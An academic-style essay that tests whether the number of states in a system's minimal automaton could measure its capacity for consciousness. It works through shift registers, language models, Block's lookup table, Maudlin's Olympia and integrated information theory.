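Kanai and Ma call the reduced machine a system's canonical functional structure. They prove that if two deterministic systems with the same inputs and outputs have the same complete behaviour from their starting states, their canonical structures are identical except for the names of the states. To prove this, they build one machine from the behaviour alone and show that every system with that behaviour reduces to it.

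1. Let *B*(*u*) be the output after the input history *u*. The residual behaviour *B*ᵤ is what remains after *u* has happened. For any further history *v*, it gives the output *B*(*uv*).
2. Build a machine that has one state for each different residual behaviour. On receiving an input *i*, it moves from the residual behaviour after *u* to the one after *ui*.
3. Take any system with behaviour *B*, and match the state it reaches after *u* to *B*ᵤ. If two histories lead to the same state, they have the same future and so the same residual behaviour, which means the matching is never ambiguous. It also agrees with the system's outputs and transitions.
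4. Two states match the same residual behaviour exactly when they are equivalent. Once equivalent states have merged, the system is therefore the machine from step 2 under other names. The same is true of any other system with behaviour *B*.

Kanai and Ma acknowledge that this construction is old in automata theory. Their contribution is to apply it to consciousness. They argue that if functionalism is true, whatever matters for consciousness must be a property of the reduced machine or of a suitably enriched version of it.

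The matching in step 3 covers only states that the system can reach from its starting state. Every state a person can reach at forty was also reachable at birth. If the automaton starts from the person's present state and the interface stays the same, the count can therefore fall during a lifetime but never rise. A newborn then has at least as many states as the adult they become, which is an odd result for a measure of capacity. A defender of the measure could start every person's automaton at birth, but the count would then be the same at every age and would include states that a forty-year-old can no longer enter.

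### The bare count and its neighbours

Kanai and Ma suggest that a theory should define its measures or conditions on the canonical structure, but they do not propose counting its states. They mention recurrent organisation, integration and self-modelling as possible conditions, and they leave open which structures are conscious.

No one in this literature seems committed to the bare count of states as a measure of consciousness, although several authors come close. In Scientific American, Koch described the cortex and thalamus as a single entity with "a large number of discriminable states", but he favoured Φ, which also requires integration. In *Finite State Machines with Feedback*, Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2019) define a minimal form of machine consciousness for finite-state machines but hold that it requires a dedicated architecture. In a 1969 manuscript known as *The Wild Book*, the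 mathematician John Rhodes used the complexity of finite-state machines to connect fields including group theory, evolutionary biology and psychoanalysis. This is a precedent for applying such measures to the mind, but it is not a claim that they measure consciousness.

The state count at least gives the same value to any two systems whose state-transition diagrams have the same shape, since such diagrams have the same number of states. In *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies*, Hanson and Walker (2019) argue that a quantitative theory of consciousness must meet this condition. They show that Φ does not, because permuting the binary codes that stand for a machine's states can change Φ.

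### Shift registers and counters

A shift register is a row of memory cells. At each step, every bit moves one cell along, a new bit enters at one end, and the oldest bit drops off the other. Hanson and Walker use a two-cell register as an example of an automaton. Suppose the register outputs its older bit. If we write its contents with the newer bit first, 00 and 10 both output 0, so partition refinement puts them in one group. After one more input, the older bit is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, so the group splits. The same happens to 01 and 11, so all four states remain.

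If the register is 100 cells long, any two different contents disagree in some cell, and the disagreeing bits reach the end within 99 further inputs and produce different outputs. A user can create any contents by feeding in the right 100 bits. Minimization therefore can't merge or remove any states, so the minimal automaton has 2^100 states (about 1.27 × 10^30), or 100 bits when measured as a base-2 logarithm.

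Like the register, a counter modulo 2^100 still has 2^100 states after minimisation. Its only input is a tick, and it emits a pulse each time it returns to zero. No two different counts are equivalent, because after enough ticks one of them is at zero and the other isn't. Both machines have this many states even though the register only delays its input, the counter only counts ticks, and neither has anything like perception, preference or learning.

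A person presumably has far more than 100 bits, so these examples alone don't rank a gadget above a person. But a register can be any length, and one as large as Koch's laptop disk would outrank the human cortex on his figures, just as the disk's raw repertoire did. Minimisation removes only differences that have no effect on behaviour, so it doesn't help with a memory device, where every stored bit has an effect, or with a camera that outputs its whole picture, where every pixel does.

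Other measures of the same reduced machine score these cases quite differently. One from algebraic automata theory breaks a machine into a one-way cascade of simpler parts and counts the reversible layers, those built from parts whose inputs only permute their states. A shift register of any length scores 0 because new inputs eventually replace its old contents, and a counter scores 1 whether it counts to eight or to 2^100. Nobody has shown that this number tracks consciousness, but the measure is an example of how one can accept the canonical structure without counting its states.

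The counter also raises a problem for the phrase "no future input history", which sets no time limit. Suppose one counter has just passed zero and another is one tick ahead of it. A tester would have to wait nearly the whole cycle to tell them apart, which takes about 40 trillion years at a billion ticks per second. If the tester has only an hour, all the counts more than an hour from zero look alike. That leaves about 3.6 trillion distinguishable cases, or 42 bits. The register ties with the counter over unlimited time, but it keeps its 100 bits over an hour as long as it receives at least 99 inputs.

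Limiting the time also damages the construction. The counts more than an hour away now form one group, which has no definite next state because a tick moves one count out of it and leaves the rest inside. Nixon (2026), in *The Myhill–Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction*, treats limited testers more carefully and proves that, for a fixed family of testers with limited memory and a deadline, there is still a unique smallest description that preserves everything they could observe. A larger family of testers can only make this description finer. Nixon writes that sameness "depends on who is asking", which is not a drawback for his purpose, planning by limited agents, but would be a serious drawback for a measure of what a system could experience.

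### Deterministic and other automata

The figure of 2^100 also depends on the kind of automaton. A nondeterministic automaton may have several possible next states for the same input, and it accepts a string if at least one of its possible paths ends in an accepting state. *Two-Way Finite Automata* (Pighizzini, 2012) discusses recognising strings whose *n*th symbol from the end is a particular letter. The shift register does this for the letter 1 with *n* = 100, if an output of 1 means that the string is accepted. A deterministic automaton needs 2^100 states for this, but a nondeterministic one needs only 101. At each 1, it can either stay in its starting state or begin moving through the other 100 states, one per symbol, and it accepts the string if some path reaches the last of these states exactly at the end.

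An automaton that can move back and forth along its input needs about as few states, because it can run to the end of the string, step back 100 places and read the symbol there.

Neither of these shortcuts helps much with counting. *Nondeterminism makes unary 1-limited automata concise* (2025) considers recognising a string of one repeated symbol with length exactly 2^*n*(*n* + 1). Even an automaton that may guess and move back and forth needs more than 2^*n* states, whereas one that may overwrite each symbol on its first visit needs a number proportional to *n*. So the kind of automaton that makes the shift register small doesn't make the counter small, and how a measure ranks two systems can depend on which kind of automaton it uses.

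A defender of the deterministic count can fairly answer most of this. A real register can't guess, so a device imitating the 101-state automaton would have to follow every possible guess at once. Recording which guesses are still possible takes 100 yes-or-no marks, which brings back the 2^100 states. The automaton that moves backwards needs the input to stay on the tape for rereading, so the missing memory is there. The automaton that overwrites symbols also stores information on the tape. Deterministic automata therefore seem the right choice for a system that must carry its own memory, provided that the memory is inside the system's boundary. But a person with a notebook can also reread and overwrite, so the defender still has to say whether the notebook is part of the system.

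A unique smallest form is also harder to obtain outside the deterministic case. *Minimal and Canonical Quotients for Simulation Equivalences* (2026) studies two looser standards of equivalence, under which systems count as the same if each can imitate the other's visible steps despite hidden ones. Under both, a canonical reduced form exists but need not be the smallest, and finding a smallest one is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially long on hard cases. *A Close Analysis of the Subset Construction* (2024) shows that estimating the number of states in the deterministic version of a nondeterministic automaton, even to within a polynomial factor, is PSPACE-hard. This means it is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Someone with a compact description of a brain might therefore know that the minimal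 automaton exists but have no practical way to estimate its size even roughly.

### One machine, several interfaces

Kanai and Ma concede that different inputs, outputs, interventions and time scales "may yield different canonical structures". In the parity machine, changing what the lamps display is enough to change the canonical structure, even if the states and transitions stay the same.

| What the lamps display | States that merge | State count |
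|---|---|---|
| Nothing | a, b, c and d | 1 |
| Whether the number of 1s is even | a with b, c with d | 2 |
| Whether the total number of symbols is even | a with d, b with c | 2 |
| Whether the number of 1s is even, and whether the number of 0s is even | none | 4 |

With one lamp for the 1s, the machine reduces to two states, as before. Adding a second lamp for the 0s makes all four states different from the outset, so partition refinement merges none of them, even though the mechanism hasn't changed. A single lamp for the total number of symbols also gives two states but merges different pairs, so two interfaces can produce the same count without merging the same states.

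Even the ranking of two systems can change. The thermostat has three states, so it ranks above the parity machine with one lamp and below the parity machine with two lamps.

For people, an obvious interface is sensory input and muscle movement. It works surprisingly well for locked-in syndrome, because a patient who can move only their eyes can still spell out memories and opinions over time. The resulting differences in output keep the corresponding states separate, just as a one-bit output was enough to separate every state of the shift register. But if the paralysis is complete and permanent, there is no output, and the minimal automaton has one state. Patients have later reported being awake while a muscle relaxant paralysed them. Under this interface they keep their states, because they will be able to talk when the drug wears off. It would be very strange if their experience at the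 time depended on whether the drug would ever wear off.

The natural remedy is to count readings taken inside the system as outputs. Kanai and Ma (2026) do this in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, a month after their original proposal. They now consider a structure based only on a system's external inputs and outputs incomplete, partly because a large enough lookup table could share it. In the new version, two states are equivalent only if every admissible internal reading gives the same result for both after every admissible intervention on the system's internal parts.

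Their example is a machine with two bits, *x* and *y*. At each step *x* takes the old value of *y*, while *y* takes the old value of *x*, flipped if the input is 1. The machine outputs *x*. It can be built with two registers that are updated at every step, or with a fresh pair of components for every step, so that ten steps take 22 components, each used once. For up to ten inputs the two versions give the same outputs. But to hold *y* at 0, an experimenter would have to clamp only one part in the register version and a whole series of parts in the other. This difference is visible in the enriched structure but not at the outer interface.

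The remedy creates a new problem for counting states, because adding an intervention or a reading can separate states that were equivalent but can never merge states that were different. Each addition therefore leaves the count unchanged or raises it. With enough internal readings, the parity machine gets its four states back, and a brain gets a different state for every measurable difference in every cell. The count then depends on which interventions and readings are admissible. Kanai and Ma say that admissible ones belong to the physical organisation of the system itself, which excludes an observer's labels but doesn't specify how fine the readings should be. They also acknowledge that the known results on minimality and uniqueness do not carry over directly to the enriched structure, so the guarantee that made minimisation attractive is still unproven for the version they think consciousness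 requires.

### How much state a language model has

A language model, a program that predicts the next piece of a text, shows how much can depend on the interface. It divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and its context is the text it can take into account at once. Suppose it has 100,000 possible tokens and a context of 1,000,000 tokens. Its weights, the numbers set during training, stay fixed while it is in use.

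*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) shows that any large language model, whatever its internal design, is equivalent to a Markov chain whose states are the possible contexts. At each step the model adds a token and, when the context is full, drops the oldest one. The paper's smallest example has two tokens and a maximum context length of three, which gives 2 contexts of length one, 4 of length two and 8 of length three, for a total of 14 states.

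The larger model has about 100,000^1,000,000 states. The logarithm turns this into a modest number:

1,000,000 × log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 million bits ≈ 2.1 megabytes.

This is an upper limit on the model's state count, and it doesn't depend on how many weights the model has. The weights define the machine table, which determines each state's successor and output, and they stay fixed as the model runs. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, but its context of 2,048 tokens limits its state to about 32,000 bits, or 4 kilobytes. The intermediate values that a model stores add almost nothing, because the context already determines them. Dividing the processing of each token into 1,000 smaller steps would add only about 10 bits.

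How close a model comes to the limit depends on how many contexts it treats differently. A broken model that gave the same probabilities after every text would reduce to a single state, even though it kept all its weights. In a working model that reports exact probabilities, very few contexts would merge, since changing one early word usually alters the later probabilities slightly. More contexts would probably merge if the interface showed only the most likely next token.

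Limiting the inputs to sensible text also lowers the figure. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) points out that few words can follow a given word in meaningful language, so the effective number of contexts is far smaller than the number of possible ones. If about 1,000 tokens were plausible at each point, the limit would fall to about 10 million bits. But users can type nonsense, so the figure also depends on whether the interface is defined to allow it.

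A simpler device, a buffer that stores the last million tokens and outputs the oldest one, reaches the limit exactly. It is the shift register again, with tokens in place of bits, and all of its 100,000^1,000,000 states are distinct. By state count, no language model with this vocabulary and context can have an appreciably larger capacity for experience than this buffer, which only repeats its input after a delay. That result may not trouble someone who thinks language models have no experience, but it should trouble a defender of the count, because the count ignores everything that distinguishes the model from the buffer.

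The low figure also depends on treating the weights as fixed. If the interface allows further training, a model with a trillion 16-bit weights could hold up to 16 trillion bits of state, or 2 terabytes, about a million times as much as before. If the model can write notes to a disk inside the boundary, the disk adds its own capacity.

The same choice affects the comparison with people. Much of what a person has learned is stored in the connections between neurons. These change with experience, so over a lifetime they are part of the person's state. Over a single second they hardly change, so a description on that time scale could treat them as fixed, like the model's weights.

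### Whether evidence can settle the interface

Kanai and Ma reply that this dependence doesn't make the construction arbitrary. In their view, it shows that a theory of consciousness must specify which interactions and interventions matter for conscious states, and the theory can be right or wrong about that. This standard is reasonable, since scientists often have to choose their variables before they can measure anything, and they improve the choice as evidence comes in.

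Some evidence bears on the choice of interface. The patients who were awake under a muscle relaxant count against an interface that consists only of movement. The cerebellum helps to time and coordinate movements, so an interface that recorded every muscle precisely would preserve many cerebellar distinctions. Since people can lose the cerebellum with little effect on consciousness, a theorist has a reason to prefer an interface that leaves those distinctions out.

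The most familiar evidence in consciousness research can't test a state count, because it compares the same brain awake and asleep, or before and during anaesthesia, and the count is the same in both conditions. A capacity measure like this has to be tested on lasting differences, such as those from injury, development or species, which provide fewer clear cases. Experiments that perturb a system are more plentiful, but they show which distinctions affect its later behaviour or internal workings, not which ones affect experience. People's reports can help to fill that gap, but bees don't give reports, and a language model's reports can't be taken at face value because it learned to produce sentences about experience from people who wrote them.

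The human evidence may therefore be consistent with several interfaces that agree about people but disagree about other systems. One might count learned connections as state only if the system changes them in ordinary use, while another might count them whenever training could change them. Both count a person's synapses, which change over a lifetime. The language model has 16.6 million bits under the first interface and up to 16 trillion under the second, and Koch's crude figure of 20 billion bits for the cortex lies between them.

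## Checking the count against lookup tables and unused machinery

Minimising an automaton removes every internal difference that never affects its behaviour. We can test whether this removes too much by imagining two machines, one that converses like a person but only looks up its replies, and one with a lot of machinery that never moves.

### A table that holds a conversation

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) describes a machine that can keep up an hour's typed conversation by looking up every reply. A team of programmers lists every sentence a judge might type first and writes one sensible reply to each, perhaps in the voice of a single character such as Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha. They do the same for everything the judge might say next, and so on until the hour is full. When the judge types something, the machine follows the matching branch and prints the reply stored there.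 It would respond sensibly to anything, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because a programmer thought of every clever remark in advance. By intelligence he meant thought or reason, but the machine tests theories of experience just as well.

To estimate the lookup table's size, Block borrows a figure of 10^30 grammatical twenty-word English sentences, supposes that 10^15 of them make sense, and allows a hundred sentences in an hour, which gives 10^1,500 conversations. The branching version is smaller because it stores only one reply to each thing the judge might say. If the judge types half the sentences, there are (10^15)^50 = 10^750 possible sequences of the judge's sentences, and the table stores a final reply for each. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 particles, and the branching table exceeds that number at the sixth exchange, about seven minutes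 into the hour.

McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, allows longer messages of up to 85 words, drawn mostly from the 10,000 most common words. He estimates about 10^367 possible messages for a single turn, so fifty turns would need about 10^18,350 entries. The table must also store response delays, he points out, because a person takes longer to divide 40803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702. The judge's typing speed could matter too, since a judge could type the same line slowly, then quickly, and ask which was which. McDermott avoids the many extra entries this would require by assuming that each message arrives all at once, which is again a choice of interface.

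Suppose that the table reproduces exactly what Aunt Bertha would type, that her replies depend only on what the judge has typed, and that both stop replying after an hour. We can then use Block's assumptions and Koch's crude figure for the cortex to compare their sizes in three ways.

| What is counted | The table | Aunt Bertha |
|---|---|---|
| Parts | about 10^750 stored replies | 20 billion cortical neurons |
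| States before minimising | about 2,490 bits | 20 billion bits |
| States after minimising, for an hour's typing | at most about 2,440 bits | the same |

The table has far more parts than Aunt Bertha but far fewer states before minimising, because the stored replies never change. Only the machine's place in the tree changes, much as a language model's context changes while its weights stay fixed.

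Minimising merges nearly all of the table's states, although the count may fall by only about 50 bits. Nothing follows the last exchange, so final entries with the same reply become one state, and there are only 10^15 possible replies. The largest remaining layer, after 49 exchanges, has up to 10^735 entries, or about 2,440 bits. Aunt Bertha's count falls much further, from 20 billion bits to the same 2,440 or fewer. She starts from one state of mind, so the number of states she can reach that typing could distinguish cannot exceed the number of things the judge could have typed.

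### What a canonical functionalist has to accept

Systems with the same complete behaviour have the same reduced automaton, so they get exactly the same count. Kanai and Ma acknowledge what this implies for lookup tables in *Canonical Functionalism*. A table that only pairs each current input with an output is not a problem, because it has no record of the conversation so far. But a table with an entry for every history, and a rule for moving to the next entry, has the person's canonical structure. Anyone who holds that this structure settles all the facts about consciousness must say that the table is conscious if the person is. Kanai and Ma do not endorse that conclusion, but they say that anyone who rejects it must name the further property that the table lacks.

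In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, the philosopher Pelczar accepts the conclusion. His version replaces a person's whole brain with a computer that looks up patterns of nerve signals in a huge set of spreadsheets. Each row gives the signals to send to the muscles and the number of the sheet to open next. The computer needs more than one sheet because a body that always gave the same response to the same signals could never learn. In Pelczar's view, beliefs and other cognitive properties are properties of how the signals leaving a brain depend on the signals entering it. He argues that, as a matter of natural law, two brains alike in this respect also have the same experience.

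David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson object that such a table is static. Its makers wrote every entry in advance, and only the active entry varies, whereas a person's thoughts on Monday help to produce the state that governs their responses on Tuesday. Pelczar replies that which sheet is open also depends on what happened earlier. To answer the point about writing the entries in advance, he imagines a demon who listed every possible state of his brain before he was born. The list alone would not stop him from having a mind, and he thinks he would still have one if the demon used the list to move his brain from each state to the next. The first reply is a good answer to the charge that the table's past has no effect on it. The demon example is less convincing, because a reader who doubts that the table thinks may also doubt that a brain moved in this way does.

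McDermott disputes Block's argument that the lookup table is stupid because its programmers did all the thinking. Suppose a program correctly models Aunt Bertha's mind. During an hour it would pass through finitely many states and almost certainly never repeat one, so its possible runs form a tree. A mechanical procedure could then rewrite the program as a table without anyone thinking up a reply. McDermott regards the table as an optimised version of the program, with the same intelligence but a shorter lifespan. He deliberately sets experience aside, however, and canonical functionalists and their critics disagree about whether a rewriting that preserves behaviour also preserves experience.

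### The table cannot exist

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber argues that no memorising machine that fits in the universe could last through more than a very short test. Scott Aaronson, also a computer scientist, argues that philosophers should care whether a program grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, as a lookup table does, or only modestly. So if a device the size of a room has talked sensibly for an hour on whatever subjects the judge chose, it must be producing its replies from something far more compact than a complete table.

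Block replies that his argument requires only that the table be logically possible. He also suggests that a smaller set of trees, helped by conversational tricks, might do as well as an ordinary distracted person. McDermott answers that nobody has shown how to shrink the table significantly without serious research on language and reasoning, and that a program produced by such research would no longer be trivial. Shieber, Aaronson and McDermott have the stronger argument about what we should infer from a conversation.

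But evidence about what is inside a device does not establish what experience consists in. McDermott quotes Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, who make a similar distinction about Alan Turing's proposal to test machines by conversation. A lookup table that passes the test but could not exist would refute Turing if he was defining thought, but not if he only meant that anything that passes in the actual world thinks. Likewise, someone who says that capacity for experience *is* the size of the minimal automaton has to accept what that implies about the table, even if nobody could build it, while someone who says only that the two go together in systems that can exist may ignore the table.

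Small tables are still a problem for that weaker claim, because they are easy to build. A table for the thermostat's first ten readings has 2,047 entries and fits in a few kilobytes. In simple systems like this, a mechanism and its table also have the same count, and the size of the universe doesn't rule out the table. Block also describes a computer that calculates the path of every particle in your body to work out what you would type. He thinks this machine is not intelligent either, but its size need not grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. He also suggests a more feasible version that simulates neurons instead. The neuron simulation would have the same boundary count as you for the same typing, and the feasibility argument does not exclude it.

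### Olympia and the parts that never move

Every entry in a full lookup table would be used in some conversation. But Tim Maudlin's 1989 thought experiment concerns machinery that plays no part in the run under discussion.

1. Assume that running a certain program on a certain input produces an experience. An ordinary machine does this in, for example, 1,000 steps.
2. Record those steps and build a simpler machine that repeats them in order. In Maudlin's story an arm travels along a row of water troughs. This machine matches the ordinary one on the recorded input, but it would go through the same motions on any other input, so it is not running the program.
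3. Next to each step, install a spare copy of the ordinary machine, ready to take over if the input departs from the record. Maudlin calls the whole assembly Olympia. It would now respond correctly to every input, so it is running the program.
4. On the recorded input, no spare copy ever moves. If someone jams the links to the copies, Olympia no longer runs the program, but every event in the run stays the same.
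5. If the experience depends on running the program, jamming links that were never going to be used would therefore end it.

Maudlin found this unacceptable because he assumed that what a system experiences during a period depends on its physical activity in that period. He concluded that this assumption is incompatible with the view that the right computation is enough for experience.

Jamming the links also changes the state count. Suppose the ordinary machine has 2^20 states, none of them redundant. Olympia with working links behaves in the same way, so its minimal automaton also has 20 bits. Before minimisation, the spare copies alone would add 20,000 bits. With the links jammed, Olympia can only go through a fixed sequence of about 1,000 states, which is 10 bits. Minimisation removes the spare copies, but jamming the links still halves the number of bits, even though the run is the same.

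Whether this is absurd depends on what the count is supposed to measure. If it measures capacity for experience, it should drop when Olympia's unused links are jammed. A person in a dark room is still able to see a street, and that capacity includes states the person isn't currently in. Olympia with working links could likewise have had other experiences on other inputs. The drop is a bigger problem for Tononi's explanation of why a blank screen is a rich experience, because in that explanation the states a person could have entered help determine what the person experiences now. Someone who says the count measures capacity must still say whether jammed Olympia feels anything during the run. If it does, the experience did not depend on implementing the program, and there is no longer a reason to count the program's states. If it does not, links that the run never uses affect whether Olympia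 has an experience.

Eric Barnes replied in 1991 that the causal history of an activity matters as well as the activity itself. In an ordinary computer, the input and the stored data help to cause each step, whereas Olympia's arm would have moved along the troughs anyway. On this view, Olympia was never doing the right kind of computing, with or without its links. Colin Klein (2008) proposed that implementation depends on the dispositions of the parts actually at work. A system can then run a program on some inputs without being able to run it on all of them, and superfluous structure no longer matters. Klein's reply may save the idea that experience is computational, but it is a problem for counting states. If a stretch of computing does not require the whole machine table, the size of the table is a strange measure of that computing.

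Kanai and Ma offer a later reply in their June 2026 paper on simulated consciousness. They count a possible response only if the part responsible for it is also active in the actual run. In their example, a two-bit machine, each bit takes the other's old value, and an input of 1 flips one of them. If both bits start at 0 and the machine receives only 0s, it stays in that state and never visits the other three. Those three states still count because the machine reads and overwrites both registers at every step, so the parts responsible for them are active. Olympia's spare copies are idle during the run, so they don't count.

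The distinction between an unvisited state and an unused part is useful, but Kanai and Ma's definition does not clearly support it. They say that idle parts fail their requirement that interventions have systematic effects. Yet if someone changes the input and triggers one of Olympia's copies, the effects are systematic. Requiring a part to be active on the actual run therefore looks like an extra condition. That condition would exclude any group of neurons that stayed silent during an experience, whereas Tononi thinks that silent neurons that are ready to fire contribute to it. It would also make the count depend on the run, which is awkward for a measure of capacity.

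### Reading the machine's internal parts

Kanai and Ma's repair for lookup tables is the enriched equivalence from the same June paper, which also compares states by internal readings after internal interventions. If *T*(*x*, *a*, *w*, *J*) is the sequence of readings *J* that a system gives after starting in state *x*, undergoing intervention *a* and receiving inputs *w*, then *x* and *y* are equivalent when

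*T*(*x*, *a*, *w*, *J*) = *T*(*y*, *a*, *w*, *J*) for every admissible *a*, *w* and *J*.

Merging equivalent states gives the mechanism-enriched canonical structure. If the only interventions are ordinary inputs and the only reading is the output, this is the same as the old canonical structure.

Kanai and Ma apply this to a table that stores the two-bit machine's output for every input history. An experimenter can set the machine's first bit to 1 and see what follows, but nothing in the table corresponds to that bit unless part of the table is built to hold and update it. The two therefore have different enriched structures, even though they produce the same outputs for every input history.

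The repair works for comparing mechanisms, but it helps much less with counting states. In the two-bit machine, the outputs alone separate all four states, so reading the second bit leaves the count at four. An internal reading can even give a table a higher count than the mechanism it copies, as a smaller example shows. The two-state form of the parity machine has a single register that flips whenever the input is 1. A table that does the same for up to two inputs has seven entries.

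| Inputs so far | Lamp |
|---|---|
| none | even |
| 0 | even |
| 1 | odd |
| 0, 0 | even |
| 0, 1 | odd |
| 1, 0 | odd |
| 1, 1 | even |

At the boundary, partition refinement first groups the entries by what the lamp shows. Until the table runs out, an input of 0 leads to an entry in the same group and an input of 1 leads to an entry in the other, so neither group splits. The table reduces to two states, the same as the register machine.

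The table's place in the tree records how many inputs it has received. If the count of states includes that number as an internal reading, an even entry after one input no longer matches an even entry after two, and the table has five states. If the reading is instead the exact address of the current entry, the table has seven. The register machine still has two states even when its register is read directly. For ten inputs, the table would have 2 states with no internal reading, 21 with the number of inputs, and 2,047 with the exact address.

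The address meets the conditions that Kanai and Ma set, though a defender of the count might want to exclude it as a mere detail of the table. It is a physical condition that determines what the table does next, and changing it changes the table's later outputs in a regular way. If the address is counted, a clumsy copy scores higher than the mechanism it imitates, and if it is excluded, the two tie again. A count taken at the boundary therefore ignores how a system works, while an enriched count depends on which parts of the system are read.

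Pelczar's example shows how hard it would be to find out which parts to read. Suppose a region deep in your brain is in one state when you believe something and in another when you disbelieve it. A surgeon switches the region to the other state and at the same moment rewires its connections, so that the rest of your brain carries on exactly as before. Pelczar argues that your belief has not changed. He compares the region to a rod that normally spins a magnet but has come loose, so that turning it no longer produces an electric field. Someone who thinks the region's own state matters will disagree, but nothing you say or do could settle the question, because the operation doesn't change your words or behavior. Introspection would not be a reliable test either, because it is often wrong about beliefs. The same difficulty would arise for a region that someone thought contributed to experience.

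Kanai and Ma also leave open whether one system could support experience at several grains at once. This does not affect their main claim, which is only that two systems with the same structure at the relevant grain share whatever conscious properties depend on that structure. But it is a problem for a state count, because a system with several admissible grains would have several counts, and the enriched structure does not determine whether to take the largest, add them up or choose one.

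## Adding integration to size

In integrated information theory (IIT), which Tononi set out in 2004, the right grain is the one at which Φ is highest. Φ measures how much is lost when the system is split in the way that loses least. For Tononi, a large repertoire matters only if splitting the system would lose something. The camera fails this test because its photodiodes work just as well apart. Tononi and his colleagues have redefined Φ several times, and a result about one version often doesn't carry over to another.

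### Φ for two cells

Take two memory cells, A and B, each of which is on or off. At every tick, A takes B's old value and B takes A's old value. The 2004 definition of Φ works like this:

1. Perturb one side. Switch A on and off at random and watch B at the next tick. B follows A perfectly, so 1 bit passes from A to B.
2. Perturb the other side. Randomise B and watch A, which gives another bit.
3. Add the two. The cut between A and B carries 2 bits.
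4. Find the weakest cut. Two cells can only be divided in one way, so Φ is 2 bits. In a larger system, repeat the first three steps for every division into two parts, and choose the one that carries the least information relative to the capacity of its smaller part. The information it carries is Φ.

If the cells are rewired so that each keeps its own value, they still have four possible states, but randomising one has no effect on the other, so Φ is 0. Koch's laptop disk is a larger example of the same thing.

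For one-way connections, Φ depends on the version of the theory. Suppose A keeps its value and B copies A. One bit passes from A to B and none comes back, so the 2004 definition gives 1 bit. Version 3.0, from 2014, cuts influence in one direction at a time. Cutting influence from B to A changes nothing, so Φ is 0. Hanson and Walker point out that this makes feedback necessary for consciousness by definition. The shift register with 2^100 states has a Φ of 1 bit in the 2004 version, whatever its length, and 0 in version 3.0, either of which is an improvement on the state count.

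Version 3.0 also compares more than the earlier definition. It works out what the present state of each group of elements implies about the system's past and future, then measures how much a cut changes this whole set of probabilities. Version 4.0, from 2023, uses two numbers. The first, φₛ, measures how strongly a candidate system resists being cut. *Integrated information theory* (2026) explains that a patch of matter supports consciousness only if its φₛ exceeds that of every patch overlapping it, and that the right grain is the one that maximises φₛ. The second, Φ, is the sum of the contributions of the selected system's parts and of the relations among them.

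This settles the choice of grain in principle, but the search is enormous. The 302 nerve cells of *C. elegans* can be divided in two in about 4 × 10^90 ways, and the search must also cover other patches and grains. Mayeux (2026), in *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates*, puts the limit of exact calculation at roughly a dozen units.

### How Φ depends on the number of states

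Marshall, Gomez-Ramirez and Tononi (2016), in *Integrated Information and State Differentiation*, used two measures to study how Φ in version 3.0 relates to the number and variety of a system's states. D₁ is the number of different states the system enters at the next tick when an experimenter sets it to each possible state in turn. D₂ adds up how much the individual elements vary. An element that comes on with probability *u* contributes *u*(1 − *u*), which is largest, at 0.25, when it comes on half the time. If two cells are always both on or both off, equally often, D₁ is 2 and D₂ is 0.5. If only one of them varies, and it comes on half the time, D₁ is still 2 but D₂ is 0.25.

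D₁ matters because a system's present state has to carry information about its past. If two cells always go to 00, whatever state they were in before, their present state gives no information about the previous one, and their "cause information" is 0. In the paper's example, it rises to 0.5 when the cells can enter two states and to 1 when they can enter four, each from a different predecessor.

From such limits Marshall and colleagues derive a ceiling for a system of *n* on-or-off elements:

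Φ ≤ (2^*n* − 1) × 3*n*²/4

The maximum Φ is 9 for two elements and 76,725 for ten, so a high Φ requires many elements. Marshall and colleagues also show that a high average Φ across all states requires high differentiation. They then used simulated evolution to produce artificial networks with integrated structures, and found that Φ rose roughly linearly with differentiation across several network sizes and wiring patterns.

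A system can be highly differentiated and still have no integration. If the 480 billion bits on Koch's disk simply keep their values, D₂ is 120 billion but Φ is 0. Differentiation can therefore stand in for Φ only in a system already known to be integrated, and Marshall and colleagues set this condition for using it on brains. In this theory, high Φ requires a large repertoire as well as integration, and the weakest cut determines how much of that repertoire counts.

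### Simple systems with a large Φ

A high Φ does not require interesting behaviour. In 2006 the neuroscientist Anil Seth and colleagues proved this for the 2004 definition, using a Hopfield network, a model in which every neuron receives signals from all the neurons. Here, every neuron's new value is the same sum of plus or minus 2 from the first neuron, plus or minus 4 from the second, plus or minus 8 from the third, and so on. The sign is minus if that neuron's old value was negative and plus otherwise. In a network of three, the third neuron's 8 is larger than the other two contributions combined, so it always determines the sign of the sum. Within two ticks, all three neurons settle at 14 or all three settle at −14. Larger networks behave the same way and also have only two resting states.

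The Φ of such a network is nevertheless *n* bits, where *n* is the number of neurons. No two patterns of signs give the same sum, so if someone randomises the signals from *k* neurons, the value of any other neuron shows which of the 2^*k* patterns occurred. A cut between those *k* neurons and the rest therefore has *k* bits crossing it one way and *n* − *k* bits the other way, a total of *n* bits for every cut. Someone who reads only the sign of the last neuron needs an automaton with two states. With a billion neurons, the automaton's size is therefore 1 bit, while Φ is a billion bits.

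Seth and colleagues also found that Φ depends on the choice of variables. If each neuron's variable is just its sign, the network behaves as before, but at most 1 bit can cross in each direction, so Φ is no more than 2. IIT's rule is to take the description with the highest Φ, so this dull network gets its highest score.

Aaronson's 2014 *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* makes a similar objection based on error-correcting codes, using a definition of Φ that predates version 3.0. In a small example of his calculation, a machine stores four numbers from 0 to 100. At each tick, it treats them as the coefficients of a polynomial, evaluates the polynomial at 1 and 2, and stores two copies of each value's remainder after division by 101. The weakest cut separates the two copies of the first remainder from the two copies of the second. Each side's new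 value depends on the other side's old numbers, so log₂ 101, or about 6.66 bits, crosses in each direction. Φ is about 13.3 bits, half of the 26.6 bits that the four numbers can hold.

With *n* numbers that each have *p* possible values, where *p* is a prime much larger than *n*, the same construction gives

Φ = (*n*/2) log₂ *p*.

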